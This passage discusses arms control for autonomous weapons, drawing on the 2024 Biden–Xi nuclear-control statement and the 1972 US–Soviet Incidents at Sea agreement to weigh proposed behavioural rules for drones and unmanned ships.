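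In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth's factors favor this promise much more than a ban on autonomous drones, because only two leaders had to agree and neither wanted to give a machine that decision anyway.

But neither side can check the promise, and it covers only the final decision. Software could still detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. The statement also does not mention conventional weapons, so it would not stop two swarms from shooting at each other.

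An agreement on incidents could deal with that more directly. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. In 1972, the two governments agreed that their ships would not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other, and would signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together. Officers from the two navies then met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit any weapons, and it remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved.

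Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Governments could agree on how their drones and unmanned ships should behave near each other, and on which areas those machines must not enter. They could also give unmanned ships a visible or electronic signal that no crew is on board.

Such rules largely avoid the problem of hidden software, because they concern behaviour that others can observe. Radar can measure how close a drone has come, whatever software it runs. Keeping two swarms at least six kilometres apart would also give officers time to work out what was happening, since a swarm flying at 50 metres a second takes two minutes to cover that distance.

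The naval agreement set no fixed distance and relied on captains' judgement, but programmers of autonomous weapons would need an exact number. An aggressor could also follow the rules until the morning of a planned attack, so the rules would mainly help prevent wars that neither side wants.

China and the United States agreed in 2014 on non-binding rules for encounters between their ships, which negotiators could extend to unmanned ships. But China may be hard to persuade, because its leaders would prefer American forces to stay away from their coast altogether. Rules that make close encounters safer also make it easier for the United States to keep sending drones there.
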